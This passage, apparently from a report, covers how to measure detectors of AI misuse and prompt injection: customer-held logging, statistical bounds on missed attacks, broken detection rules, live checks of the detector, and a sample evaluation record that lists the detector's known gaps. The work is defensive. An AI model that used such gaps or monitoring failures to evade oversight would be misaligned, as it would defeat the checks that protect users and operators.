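Anthropic tried two ways of handling this conflict in 2026. Some of its business customers had an arrangement called zero data retention, under which the company analysed prompts and answers and then discarded them. On June 9, Anthropic began keeping these customers' data from its most capable models for 30 days, citing attempted fraud and sophisticated cyberattacks, according to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*. Customers objected, and Anthropic withdrew the requirement when it released Fable 5.1.

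Its replacement, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, keeps the data in the customer's cloud account, encrypted with the customer's keys, but Anthropic's automated systems still check it for misuse. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* explains that any flag goes to the customer and nobody at Anthropic reads it. Customers also decide how long to keep the data, as The Stack reports, and OpenAI had introduced a similar policy a month before Fable 5.1. Anthropic's system entered public beta in November. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*, says it is meant to find misuse spread across many requests.

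This is better for measuring detectors than discarding everything, because a new detector could still be run on the text if the customer agrees. But only the customer's staff can label the text, so Anthropic can't have its own staff review a random sample, and it can't calculate precision for these customers unless they report how many flags were correct.

Customers could share counts without sharing any text. Suppose 200 customers with equal amounts of traffic each review 500 random unflagged conversations and find no attacks. The rule of three gives each customer an upper limit of 0.6% on the attack rate in its unflagged conversations. Pooling the 100,000 reviews lowers the limit for their combined unflagged traffic to 0.003%. They would all have to use the same definition of an attack, and Anthropic would need some evidence that their reviewers could recognise one.

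Sending flags to the customer also relies on the customer wanting to stop the abuse. A bank would probably act on a warning about a rogue employee. But if the customer is running the scam, as the dating-app studio was, the warning goes to the attacker. Limiting the system to customers Anthropic has vetted would reduce this risk, though someone could still take over a vetted customer's account.

### Checking that a detector still works

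All these records can be misleading if a detector has stopped working without anyone noticing. This can happen to the detection rules in SIEMs, systems that collect an organisation's security logs and raise alerts. *2022 Report The State SIEM Detection Risk* (2022), from the security company CardinalOps, found that 15% of rules were broken and would never raise an alert, because of common problems such as misconfigured data sources and missing fields.

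CardinalOps analysed more than 3,000 rules in 2024 and found that 18% were broken. *Enterprise SIEMs are detecting only 21 percent of threat techniques* (BetaNews, 2025) reports a figure of 13% from a study of more than 13,000 rules. The samples differ, so the fall may not be a real improvement. CardinalOps also sells help with such problems, and the organisations it studies may not be typical. Even so, more than one rule in ten was broken in each of these studies, and an AI service's detectors depend on data feeds that can fail in the same ways.

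Broken rules also inflate coverage figures. Suppose a company has one rule for each of 32 techniques on a list of 40, and counts its coverage as 80%. If four of those rules can't raise an alert, its real coverage is at most 70%.

A broken detector raises no flags, which looks just like a period without attacks. Open Security Architecture's draft warns that a sudden drop in alerts may come from evasion or a failed data feed. A service can test for a failed feed in four steps:

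1. Choose an attack that can do no harm and that the detector has always scored far above the threshold.
2. Send it through each product by the same route as customers' requests.
3. Check that the flag reaches both the log and the reviewers.
4. Send an ordinary harmless request and check that it passes.

These test attacks should be easy to detect, so that a miss points to a fault in the system. Attacks planted to measure recall, by contrast, should include difficult ones. The harmless request is there because a faulty detector may instead flag everything.

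If the service runs this check every hour, it will discover a complete failure within an hour. Partial failures take longer to find. If a fault lets a random 10% of requests bypass the detector, a single test attack has a 10% chance of revealing it. Raising that chance to 95% takes 29 test attacks, because 1 − 0.9<sup>29</sup> is about 0.95.

### An example record

The next table is a complete record of a hypothetical evaluation. The detector being tested looks for prompt injections in documents and tool outputs by reading the internal signals of the model it protects. Ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

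| Field | Entry | Error that can follow if the field is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Detector version | Injection filter 3.2 | Readers apply the result to a later version |
| Protected model | Assistant 7.1 | The team overlooks a model update that changed the detector's scores |
| Threshold | 0.82, set on harmless items from September and frozen on November 2 | A lower threshold looks like a better detector |
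| Policy and unit | Injection policy 4; each document or tool output counts once | Readers mistake a policy change for drift, or compare documents with accounts |
| Test set | November 2026 set, version 1 | An easier set of attacks looks like an improvement |
| Latest threat intelligence | October 31, 2026 | Readers assume that the test covers a method discovered in November |
| Recall on instructions that change the task | 168 of 200: 84% (78%–88%) | An overall average hides the weaker type |
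| Recall on instructions to steal data | 190 of 200: 95% (91%–97%) | An overall average hides the difference in risk |
| Recall on cases found by outsiders | 9 of 15: 60% (36%–80%) | The company relies on attacks that it already knew how to find |
| False positives | 42 of 40,000 harmless items: 0.105% (0.08%–0.14%) | A detector that flags too much looks excellent |
| Flags in October | 67,500 among 60 million items; reviewers confirmed 4,500 attacks | Nobody can calculate precision or plan the reviewers' work |
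| Random sample of unflagged items | 30,000 reviewed; no attacks found | The team treats a lack of known misses as a lack of misses |
| Labelling method | A language model labels each item and a specialist checks suspected attacks; together they caught 45 of 50 planted attacks | The reviewers' own misses make recall look higher |
| Comparison with version 3.1 | On the same 400 attacks, 3.2 caught 14 that 3.1 missed, and missed 6 that 3.1 caught | A difference between two test sets looks like progress |
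| Check of the live system | 30 of 30 test attacks flagged and 10 of 10 harmless requests passed, November 9 | A disconnected detector looks like a quiet month |
| People responsible | The detection team ran the test; a separate team chose the attacks | Readers can't tell whether the developers chose attacks they knew the detector would catch |
| Known gaps | No images, few documents in languages other than English, no attacks split between documents | Readers apply the recall figures to attacks that nobody tested |
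| Next review | December 7, or within two working days of a new technique or incident | An old result stays in use after attackers have changed their methods |

Counts matter because a percentage alone doesn't show how much evidence supports it. A recall of 84% could mean that a detector caught 168 of 200 attacks or 21 of 25, and the 95% confidence interval for the second would run from 65% to 94%. One participant in NIST's workshops complained that people who monitor AI systems ignore uncertainty altogether.

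Counts also let a reader make calculations that the testers didn't. The reviewers caught 90% of the planted attacks and found no real ones in a sample of 30,000 unflagged items, which implies that fewer than 3 / (30,000 × 0.9), or 0.011%, of unflagged items were attacks, or at most about 6,700 misses in October. With 4,500 confirmed attacks, recall on live traffic was at least 40% if the reviewers recognise real attacks as often as planted ones. The record shouldn't combine this figure with the 84% and 95%, because the 40% is a lower limit and the other two are results on two types of collected attack.

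The October flags included 63,000 false alarms from about 60 million harmless items, a false-positive rate of 0.105%, the same as in the test. If the live rate had been three times as high, the test's harmless items would have been a poor match for the service's traffic.

Version 3.2 caught eight more attacks overall than version 3.1, but this is not conclusive evidence that it is better. If the two versions were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 14 to 6 would occur about 12% of the time.

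The company should restrict access to the known gaps. The record contains no customer text, so the company can keep it for years, even if it deletes the underlying requests after 30 days. After that deletion, nobody can relabel the requests if the policy changes. The team should also keep the attacks it wrote itself, because it can relabel and rerun them without storing anyone's private conversations.
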